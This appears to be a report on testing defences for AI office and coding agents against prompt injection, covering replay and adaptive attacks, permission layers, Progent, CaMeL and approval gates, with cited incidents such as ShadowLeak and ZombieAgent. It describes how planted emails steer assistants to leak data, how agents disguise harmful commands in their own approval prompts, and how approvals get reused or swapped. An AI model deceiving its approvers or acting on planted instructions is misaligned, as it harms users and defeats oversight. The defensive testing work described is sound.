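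OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT open links only exactly as it received them and refuse to add anything to them, even when told to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. That closed the original leak. Radware then found a modified attack, ZombieAgent, that got data out through links ChatGPT opened unchanged, and so never broke OpenAI's rule, as Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes. Radware reported the new attack in September 2025, the same month it announced ShadowLeak, and OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, describes this second fix as a limit on opening links from emails, with some exceptions.

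Replaying the ShadowLeak email after the first fix would have shown that the fix stopped that attack, but not that ChatGPT had stopped leaking mail. OpenAI's rule covered how ChatGPT handled links, and private data could still reach a stranger in other ways. A tester who writes down the harm before starting, such as customer data reaching an outside address, is more likely to look for those other ways than one who writes down the step that failed.

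### What controlled tests have found

Radware's case involves one product and one determined research team. Several groups have measured the same problem across many defences by comparing static attacks, which an attacker chooses in advance, with adaptive ones, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks and got past all of them. Most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences were meant for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. Two of the prompt injection defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, work by making the user's real request stand out from the outside text. Static attacks from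 AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave their attackers ample computing power and picked the method they thought most likely to work against each one. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against ranking the defences by the results. The paper is strong evidence that a good score on a static test means little, but it does not show how much effort a real attacker would need.

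*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. Its attacker does not know which defence is in use, sees only whether each attempt succeeded, and has six rounds to revise the attack with help from a commercial model. This modest effort still got past several defences that had looked strong. The table gives some of the success rates for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

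| Defence | What it does | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text and removes what looks like an attack | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Works in the same way with another classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

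PIGuard had a perfect static score, but on every model it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half. Some defences that restrict what the agent may do resisted attack much better. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, success rates stayed at or below 11% in every group of tasks, under both kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the fact that rewording an attack can fool a filter but does not make a forbidden tool call permitted. The success rates are still not zero, so permission systems need adaptive tests too.

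A defence can score well without doing anything, and only baseline runs, which use no defence, reveal this. In the same study, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of those runs, so every defence tested on that model looked excellent.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a similar gap with seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack had a success rate of 41.8%. Some of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save compute, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

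A much longer study suggests that short tests make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's system prompt and gave an automated attacker ten attempts per round to extract them. They tested nine configurations, one with no defence, using more than 20,000 attacks in total. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had revealed all the secrets, although most had begun to leak fragments of the prompt. The researchers then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. A defence that repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277 and then failed badly in a single response, whereas a test that stopped after 25 rounds (250 attempts) would have recorded only a few harmless fragments.

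Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code outside the model that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. To check that the filter was responsible, Deep and colleagues removed it from the configuration with every defence switched on and left the other defences in place. The attacker then got fragments of the system prompt in 23 of 5,000 attempts. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that defences outside the model can still work when the model is fooled.

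However, the perfect score needs some qualification. Deep and colleagues' scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact pieces of the system prompt, so a reply that disclosed a secret in altered form could have escaped both, as they acknowledge. They report 15,000 attacks without a leak, but the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would make 30,000. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their attacker was a user typing into a chat, whereas the office assistant's attacker is a stranger sending email, and the assistant can do harm in many ways besides its written reply. For the assistant, the tester should read what arrives in the outside mailbox and check whether a person could recover any customer's details from it.

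These studies mostly used models that were small or no longer current, but newer models are not all harder to fool. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which a team of cooperating AI agents tried to make a model call an unrelated tool. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and their strongest attacker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon had up to 150 attempts at each scenario, three recent open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted in five scenarios or fewer. Argon was also the most robust model under attack. With the same limit, it resisted in all 100 scenarios against each of three weaker Gemini models (though a separate analysis in the paper gives 99.1% for one of these pairings), and in 87 against itself. When the researchers raised the limit to 320 attempts, Argon resisted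 its own attacks in 66 scenarios.

By the earlier formula, no successes in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. A stronger attacker then succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios. The formula covers only chance variation within a given test, and here the attacker had changed. Kurakin and colleagues' figures are not estimates of the risk to Google's customers, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the model. The tool calls they tried to provoke were also harmless, and the model might have been more wary of harmful ones. But the results mean that a company should record which attacker it used and expect the record to go out of date.

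An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker's software never finds a first success to learn from. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained models to ignore planted instructions, and on Google's Gemma reduced the success rate of static attacks in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, a published program that improves its attacks by learning from successes. For most combinations of model and defence it had none, so it never improved. *RAISED* therefore limits its claims to static attacks, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A tester who uses such a program should first run it on a copy of the agent with the control off. If it finds no successful attack there either, its failure against the control is not evidence that the control works.

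### Is exact replay worth doing?

Given these results, one could argue that replaying the original attack is a waste of time, because real attackers adapt, any competent developer can block one known email, and a passed replay may give the company false confidence. NIST similarly regards the need to keep evolving security evaluations as a key challenge, because attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

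The argument is right that passing a replay test proves little, but failing one shows that the control does not work. If last week's newsletter still extracts the list, the company has no need to pay for a cleverer attack. Exact replay is also the only one of these tests that holds the attack constant, so a large difference between the two groups of runs is probably due to the control. In an adaptive test, the attacker writes different text for each version of the system, so a change in the success rate could come from the control or from how well the attacker searched.

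An adaptive test does not always cover the old attack either. Ma and colleagues required their program to produce something different from every attack it started with, and against some weak defences the new attacks did worse than the original. A company that ran only the adaptive test in those cases would have underestimated its risk. Attackers also keep using known attacks. Someone sending the same phishing email to thousands of firms, as in the campaign Barracuda analysed, has little reason to tailor it to one of them.

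Exact replay is most useful months later. The company can keep the newsletter and its expected result on file and replay the attack whenever it updates the model, edits a rule or adds a tool. If a control that used to stop the attack no longer does, the tester can compare the two versions to find out what broke.

It is also unclear how realistic adaptive tests are. Ma and colleagues' attacker can submit many versions of an attack and learn which ones work. This is easy with a public product such as ChatGPT, where attackers can practise on their own accounts. It is harder with a company's internal assistant, where each attempt requires another email to staff and risks discovery. But many internal assistants use the same few commercial models and filters, so an attacker may be able to rehearse elsewhere. A sensible company would test against an adaptive attacker, but base the number of attempts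 on how many a real attacker could make in its situation.

### The order of tests

Starting with the cheapest and most specific test means that an expensive one never has to find a simple mistake.

1. **Exact replay.** Run the recorded attack with the control off and then on. Keep its surroundings as well as its text. Shah found that Microsoft's filter flagged only one of the 32 attacks inside cloud logs and Google's flagged none, although both recognised the same attacks outside the logs. Anyone who had tested those filters by pasting in the attack alone would have passed them.
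2. **Variants with the same goal.** Keep the harm fixed and change how the attack tries to cause it. For the office assistant, the variants might use different wording, another sender, an attachment, or a recipient in the copy field. Someone other than the developer of the control should write them, and should keep some back until the developer has finished.
3. **Adaptive attack.** Give a person or a program the goal, a description of the control and a fixed number of attempts, and let them revise the attack after each result. Rebuild the copy between attempts. Use an attacker as capable as the company can reasonably get.

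A retest should also vary the employee's request. Ma and colleagues grouped their tasks by how much the user let the content the agent read determine what it did. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. The assistant read the original newsletter after the employee asked for a summary. Asking it to "deal with" the inbox instead may be considerably more dangerous, even with the same email and the same control.

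If an attack succeeds at any stage, the company starts over. The developer repairs the control, and the tester adds the successful attack to the recorded ones and replays them all. This catches a repair that stops the new attack but lets an old one back in. The adaptive stage also helps with the shortage of exercised runs, because an attacker who gets better at fooling the model makes the assistant attempt the theft more often. If the assistant writes the harmful call in 60 runs and the employee refuses every one, the company knows much more about its gate than it did from the nine attempts in the original replay.

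The written result should state the attack, the attacker and the counts, for example: "The recorded newsletter succeeded in 12 of 20 runs without the gate and in none of 20 runs with it. Nine of the runs with the gate exercised it. An outside tester who knew how the gate worked made another 200 attempts. Sixty of them exercised the gate, and none of the 200 succeeded." Because the tester revised the attack along the way, the 200 attempts are not independent trials with a fixed success rate, and the company should report the count without using it to calculate an upper bound on that rate.

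## Testing least privilege

Fixed permissions are easier to test than a model's judgement because the same call with the same credentials should produce the same result every time. It is harder to determine which part of the system enforces a permission, what harm the permission still allows, and how much ordinary work it blocks.

### Five layers of permission

An administrator can limit which tools an agent has, which arguments those tools accept, whose credentials they use, which data they can read, and which network addresses they can reach. The table shows one limit of each kind for the office assistant.

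| Layer | Limit | Effect on the newsletter attack | Ordinary work it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Remove `send_mail` | Stops it | Sending any message |
| Arguments | `send_mail` accepts only company addresses | Stops it | Replying to customers and suppliers |
| Credentials | The assistant has only the employee's own rights | None, if the employee may open the customer list | Jobs that relied on wider access, such as a report covering several departments |
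| Data | `read_file` cannot open the customer list | Protects the list, but the assistant can still mail out the inbox | Looking up a customer |
| Network | The harness can reach only the company's mail and file servers | None, because the mail server delivers the message | Opening a supplier's web page |

A short tool list can limit what an attacker can do even when other controls fail. An AWS advisory (2026) describes a flaw in AgentCore, its service for running agents, that let a logged-in user run a tool without going through the model or the security controls around it. The user could still run only the tools configured for the harness. AWS has since fixed the flaw.

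Limiting a tool's arguments disrupts less ordinary work than removing the tool. If staff need to write to customers, the administrator can permit addresses already in the customer records, which stops the newsletter attack unless the attacker is a customer. The tester should also try sending to an internal mailing list with outside members, since a rule that checks only the address would allow the message.

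The credentials layer mostly limits how far an attack can spread. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which each request carries the employee's identity and department, and the database refuses to return records the employee isn't allowed to see. An attack through the newsletter would then get nothing if the recipient had no access to the customer list. The application filters document search results, so a tester should query the document store directly as well as through the assistant. For stricter isolation, AWS recommends separate document collections with their own access policies.

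Limits on data work best when they apply before the model sees the data. In guidance covered by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering retrieved records before they enter the model's context. Once a customer list is in the context, the assistant can leak it through any tool it still has, or in its reply.

Network limits would not have helped against the newsletter. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, a planted instruction can still make the agent send data out in a plausible email if the network allows mail. Network limits are much more useful against attacks such as ShadowLeak, in which the agent opens an attacker's web address.

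### Progent: new rules for each request

A fixed rule has to suit every task the assistant might get, so it will be too loose for some and too strict for others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes new rules for each request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

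1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first rules, which let the agent search for the to-do email and do nothing else.
2. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules, checking the tool's name and arguments. It refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns a result, the language model can propose new rules. Having seen the to-do list, it proposes to allow reading recent mail and posting to Slack.
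4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions by proof, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If they would, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.
5. The agent reads the planted instruction and tries to forward the inbox. No rule allows `send_email`, so the software refuses and returns an explanation. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

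A change from rules P to rules P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if the planted text fools the model that writes the rules.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of simulated agent tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

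These headline figures come from a setting in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are more impressive for that, but they don't test the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad expansions. With the first rules frozen for the whole task, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. With a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion, it was zero. But Progent assumes a reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would always reject an attacker's address, so the zero partly reflects that assumption. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a real reviewer would have few requests to answer.

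Progent cannot stop an attack that does harm without making a forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues excluded from their evaluation two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. An email that persuaded the office assistant to leave a customer's complaint out of its summary would get past Progent in the same way.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) commits the agent to a plan before the agent reads any outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classes it as a form of the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. One reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin and permitted recipients. The interpreter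 checks the labels on a tool call's arguments before the call goes ahead.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a colleague the delivery date from a supplier's email. The first model writes a program that reads the email, has the second model find the date, and sends it to the colleague. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step that opens the customer list, because the program is already complete. The hidden text could still make the second model return a false date, and neither the program nor the labels would show the error. If the employee had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, that address would be labeled as coming from the supplier. The interpreter could then block the call or ask the employee.

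*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. Under attack on AgentDojo, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but the model processed about 2.8 times as much text. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways data could leak indirectly, for example through an error that the attacker triggers, and acknowledge that the system is vulnerable to such leaks.

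How much CaMeL reduces ordinary task completion is less settled. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction on AgentDojo comparatively modest. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of their five main models. The choice of models may explain some of the difference, since several of the models Ma and colleagues used were small and CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program in advance.

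### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo suits designs that depend on an early plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, with 560 attack cases covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task includes a helpful outside instruction the agent must follow, such as a request to log in before paying. The table gives results for two of the models, including tasks completed when there was no attack.

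| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent also completed no tasks. CaMeL's program could not adapt to what the agent found as it worked. With around 30 tools to choose from, Progent's rule-writing model often gave the agent the wrong permissions, and over a long task these errors built up until they blocked almost every useful tool.

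Li and colleagues used one static attack, which they acknowledge is weak against the newest models, so their results are better evidence about lost work than about security. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed one way to recover from a bad plan. Li had earlier led the development of DRIFT, which kept more tasks than the other two. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, although the paper also criticises DRIFT.

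A company's own work probably lies somewhere between the two benchmarks. To find out where, the tester can sample last month's requests to the office assistant and count how many a person could have planned before opening any email. A person could plan "summarise my inbox" this way, but not "do whatever the supplier needs". If most requests can't be planned in advance, CaMeL's AgentDojo results are a poor guide to what the company would lose.

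### How much adaptive testing these designs have had

Narisetty and colleagues call such systems out-of-band defences because they enforce rules outside the model. They object that most headline results for these defences come from static attacks. Filters and defensive prompts also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues tested them with adaptive ones. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo might therefore show only that a defence stops AgentDojo's attacks, which *AgentDojo* (2024) describes as relatively simple.

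The objection is right about the headline figures for Progent and CaMeL. But the paper's abstract also claims that all these defences have been validated only on static benchmarks, which its main text contradicts. Shi and colleagues tested Progent against three adaptive attacks. Two used planted text aimed at the model that writes the rules, and the third used an automated attacker. Progent approved every expansion, so the attacker only had to fool the rule-writing model. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly, and Narisetty and colleagues put the results at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

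These are useful tests, but the designers chose the attacks themselves. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small independent retest using Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model, as both the agent and the rule writer. Averaged over three groups of AgentDojo tasks and three repeats, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack was rewritten to get past it. In one of the three groups, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that group's results don't show whether the defence works. Excluding that group, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

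An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one may simply be a bad attack. The researchers suspect that disguising the harmful request as routine made the agent itself less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many model calls per task. The work has not been peer reviewed. Its authors work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle and so has a commercial interest in the good result, though not in the paper's criticism of the field.

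Ma and colleagues' study is better evidence because their program revised its attacks over several rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, the program succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% with no defence. Five defences had kept the static attack's success rate near zero on that model, and revising the attack raised that rate against all of them except Progent. Ma and colleagues also argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because the interpreter checks where a value came from, not how the text is phrased.

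These tests make it unlikely that Progent and CaMeL will collapse under adaptive attack as the filters did. But few of the attackers tried to do harm using only calls that the rules already allow, which leaves a large gap. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment, and a company can try it on a small scale. If the office assistant may write to existing customers, the tester can check whether a planted email gets one customer's details sent to another. The argument rule in the earlier table would allow that message if it were loosened to include customers.

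### Replaying at the point where the action takes effect

Everything so far assumes that the system enforces the permissions an administrator has set. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) reports a case where it did not. Amazon Quick is an AWS product for business analysis that includes AI chat agents. Administrators could block those agents only through a feature called custom permissions, because AWS's general access policies have no effect on them.

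Jason Kao, founder of the security firm Fog Security, blocked every chat agent feature in Quick for a whole test account. He then logged in as an ordinary user and sent a question about mangoes straight to the backend, the server behind the web page, and the agent answered it. Quick was enforcing the restriction only on the web page, so an administrator who checked there would have concluded that the block worked.

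Fog Security reported the flaw on March 4, 2026, and AWS finished rolling out a fix on March 12. The same request now gets an access-denied error. AWS rated the severity as "none" and did not notify customers. Kao disputes the rating because administrators were relying on a restriction that did not hold, and he argues that AWS should have told them. AWS later responded that no customer data had been at risk and that customers did not need to act. Kao had found no access across customers' accounts, which supports AWS on the extent of the harm. But a company that had to prove to an auditor that its AI agents were off would have had a false record, and a rating of "none" does not reflect that.

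Repeating the request is also a clear retest because the attack was one fixed message and the check involves no model. A single refusal is therefore strong evidence that this route is closed. It does not cover the other features that custom permissions control, such as dashboards and research, which each need their own request. In August, AWS announced a setting that withholds new AI features from chosen users until an administrator allows them (*Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions*, 2026). An administrator who turns it on can test it by sending a request for the next new feature directly to the backend.

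The general rule is to replay the attack at the point where the action takes effect, using the agent's real credentials. For the office assistant, those points are the mail server and the file server.

1. Take the `read_file` and `send_mail` calls from the record of the original attack, and substitute the invented customer list and test mailbox from the full replay.
2. Send each request directly to the server that would carry it out, using the login token that the harness gives the assistant.
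3. Check that the server refuses for the intended reason. An expired token also produces a refusal.
4. Send a permitted request with the same token, such as a message to a colleague, and check that it goes through.
5. Run the whole attack through the assistant to see what the model does after a refusal.

A limit enforced only in the harness will fail the second step, because the request does not pass through the harness. Anyone who obtains the token can therefore bypass the limit, though this does not make it useless.

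The choice of credentials matters because an agent often has more rights than its owners realise. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that a starter toolkit for AgentCore automatically created roles with broad rights across a customer's whole AWS account. If a tester wrote a narrower role for the test copy, it would pass a test that the live agent would fail. Testing with an administrator's login causes the opposite error, because it allows requests that the live agent's role would block.

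SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could expose an AgentCore agent's temporary credentials with a single prompt. They found that the agent's default role then gave access to other agents in the same account and region, including stored conversations. AWS had closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, but the role's excessive permissions remained until at least September. During those months, a replay of the original prompt would have failed, but a test with the agent's own credentials would have found the excessive permissions.

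### Failures that NVIDIA's testers keep finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of agent testing by the company's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them. NVIDIA is reporting on its own work and offers a product for isolating agents, and the account doesn't give the number of agents tested or how often each attack succeeded. It is still a useful list of places to look, because the same four failures recurred across different kinds of agent.

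The most common problem was that too many people could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. To test for this, a colleague who isn't allowed to see the customer list can ask the office's AI assistant for it.

The second failure was a tool that let the agent run arbitrary code. Lists of permitted commands gave limited protection, because developer commands that install packages or run tests also run whatever code the packages or tests contain. An agent that can only write files may still be dangerous if another program later runs one of them. The tester should check where the agent can write, as well as which commands it can run.

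Many agents also had no limits on outgoing network connections. Where limits existed, the red team had to work through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. The fourth failure was that agents could read passwords and access keys. Even when direct outgoing connections were blocked, the testers could often persuade an agent to reveal these credentials in the chat window. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's reach and giving it short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. A tester can check this by putting a dummy password wherever the agent's real one is stored, then searching for it in both the agent's replies and the outgoing traffic.

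## Testing approval gates

A mail server rejects a forbidden call every time, but an approval gate also depends on a person. In the earlier replay, the person playing the employee rejected all nine requests to mail out the customer list, but that person knew about the attack. A busy employee might have approved some of the requests, and even a careful one can't protect the list if the software sends something other than what the approval prompt showed.

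An approval has four parts that can fail separately: what the person sees, which action the approval covers, how long it lasts and how many times it can be used, and what the system then does. The table shows how a fault in each part could let the list leak even though the gate appears to work.

| Part | How the list still gets out | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee sees | The prompt shows the assistant's own description, "Send the summary to the supplier", but the attachment is the customer list. | Compare the prompt with the actual `send_mail` call. |
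| What the approval covers | The employee approves a message with a harmless attachment, and the assistant changes the file before the harness sends it. | Approve a message, change one character of the attachment, and try to send it. |
| How long and how often it is valid | The employee once approved a reply to the supposed supplier, and the gate lets that approval cover later messages to the same address. | Approve one message, then try to send a second on the same approval. |
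| What the system carries out | The employee approves a message to a colleague whose mailbox forwards everything to an outside address. | Follow the message to its final recipient. |

### What the employee sees

In many coding agents, the agent writes the text of its own approval prompts. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes an attack on this arrangement called Lies-in-the-Loop. An agent under an attacker's control gives a harmful command a harmless description, or pushes the harmful part out of view. Vendors who learned of the attack treated it as a threat their products aren't meant to resist.

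Weng calls the missing property consent integrity and sets four conditions for it:

1. Software outside the agent's control describes the action, working from the action itself.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, even if the agent has disguised them.
3. The agent cannot alter the prompt or answer it.
4. Only the exact action that the person approved can run.

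No software can fully meet the second condition, because some programs are too opaque to analyse. Weng responds by labelling such actions "uninspectable" and never presenting them as safe.

Weng's prototype writes the descriptions and checks that the approved action is the one that runs. It assumes that every action passes through it and that the agent cannot tamper with the approval prompt. On 1,330 known ways of abusing ordinary Unix programs, it flagged 90.0% and let the rest through without a prompt, always because the program was on its trusted list. But it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on that list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more missed attacks. The office assistant is an easier case, because an employee can understand a recipient and an attachment without decoding them.

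An approval request can mislead even when its details are accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers each saw 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens.

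| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, those two screens did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each.

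For the office assistant, the approval prompt should therefore show that an attachment came from the customer list, whatever the file is called. The tester can check this by having the assistant copy the list into a file with a harmless-sounding name before attaching it. The prompt relies on software that tracks where data came from, and that software can miss violations too. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' tracker caught 86.2% of violations that built up over several steps, and 75.0% when the attacks were adapted to evade it.

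### Separation of duties

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a gate and measured what its parts contribute. The design borrows a rule from accounting, that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive action, and puts four roles between the agent and the operating system:

- The planner drafts the action.
- The policy gate applies a file of 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". If nobody responds to an "ask", the gate treats it as a refusal.
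- The executor, which holds the necessary privileges, checks the approval again and runs the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 faults that show whether the system fails closed. Of the disguised attacks, 117 could run. Without a gate, 98.3% of these succeeded. A gate that matched text patterns reduced this to 43.6%, and the full design reduced it to 30.8%. Running the full design inside an operating-system sandbox, which limits where programs can write, reduced it to 7.7%. This last reduction of 23 points came from the sandbox, not the approval process.

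However, the deployed system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. (Jing first measured 20.4%, then found that the simulated sandbox had misclassified five read-only tasks as writes.) The policy gate refused none of them. All six refusals happened because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox did not, which a company could fix by making the two lists of allowed folders match.

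These figures count every "ask" as a yes, to imitate an agent that approves its own requests, so they test the software with the worst possible approver. Jing's comparison with three models that had only a written instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions uses the same convention. Disguised attacks got past those models in 89.8% to 100% of cases, but a model that correctly asked for approval was counted as letting the action through. The results also list a false-allow rate of 23.0% for the deployed system, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations and deserves as much attention as the 7.7%.

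Jing added two properties to the approval only after tests showed they were needed. The first is that an approval covers the exact bytes that will run. An early version checked only the agent's stated intention, so the agent could get a script approved and then swap its contents. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Now the gate computes a hash of the approved file, a short code that changes if any byte changes, and the executor recomputes it before running anything. After this fix, none of the seven swaps ran. Across the 31 approval attacks, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3% when the executor began checking the file, leaving three that still worked.

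The other property is that each approval works only once. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. The figure rose to 100% once approvals became single-use and the executor itself recorded each one as used.

A design review had missed two faults in the approval gate. One let the agent reuse an approval, which looked like any other permitted action in the overall results. The other crashed part of the gate, and because the system treated the crash as a refusal, the broken gate looked stricter. The ordinary tasks in a retest can expose this kind of fault.

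Jing works alone and tested one Windows machine on a self-written benchmark. The 7.7% rate comes mostly from a simulated sandbox. Running the attacks in the real sandbox gave a similar rate, 5 of 66, but the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed.

### What the approval covers, and for how long

The faults Jing found also occur in commercial products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what ran, although nothing had changed since the person gave it. In the other five, the approval outlived a change, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. (A later section covers approvals that survive a change in configuration.)

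A hash can detect changes only in the data it covers. If the office gate hashes the text of the `send_mail` call, and the call gives the attachment as a file name, someone can still replace the file without changing the hash. The same call can also have a different effect later. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* gives the example of an alias that expands to different recipients. This would happen if a mailing list gained an outside member after the employee clicked "approve". *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) discusses an approved file that hands work to other files, which can change while the approved one stays the same. The office gate should therefore hash the full list of recipients and the contents of every attachment. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some software lets the approver edit an action before approving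 it, so the tester should check that the edited version is the one sent.

An approval gate also needs to block an action once its approval is withdrawn. An employee who approves a message and then withdraws the approval expects the message not to be sent. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the system check the approval in the same indivisible step that carries out the action, so that nothing can change in between. In one experiment, coding agents tried to publish software after the owner had revoked the approval. A service that checked only whether the software had changed accepted all 12 revoked releases, while one that checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agents then published to a test area for which they had separate approval, so the refusal did not end their work.

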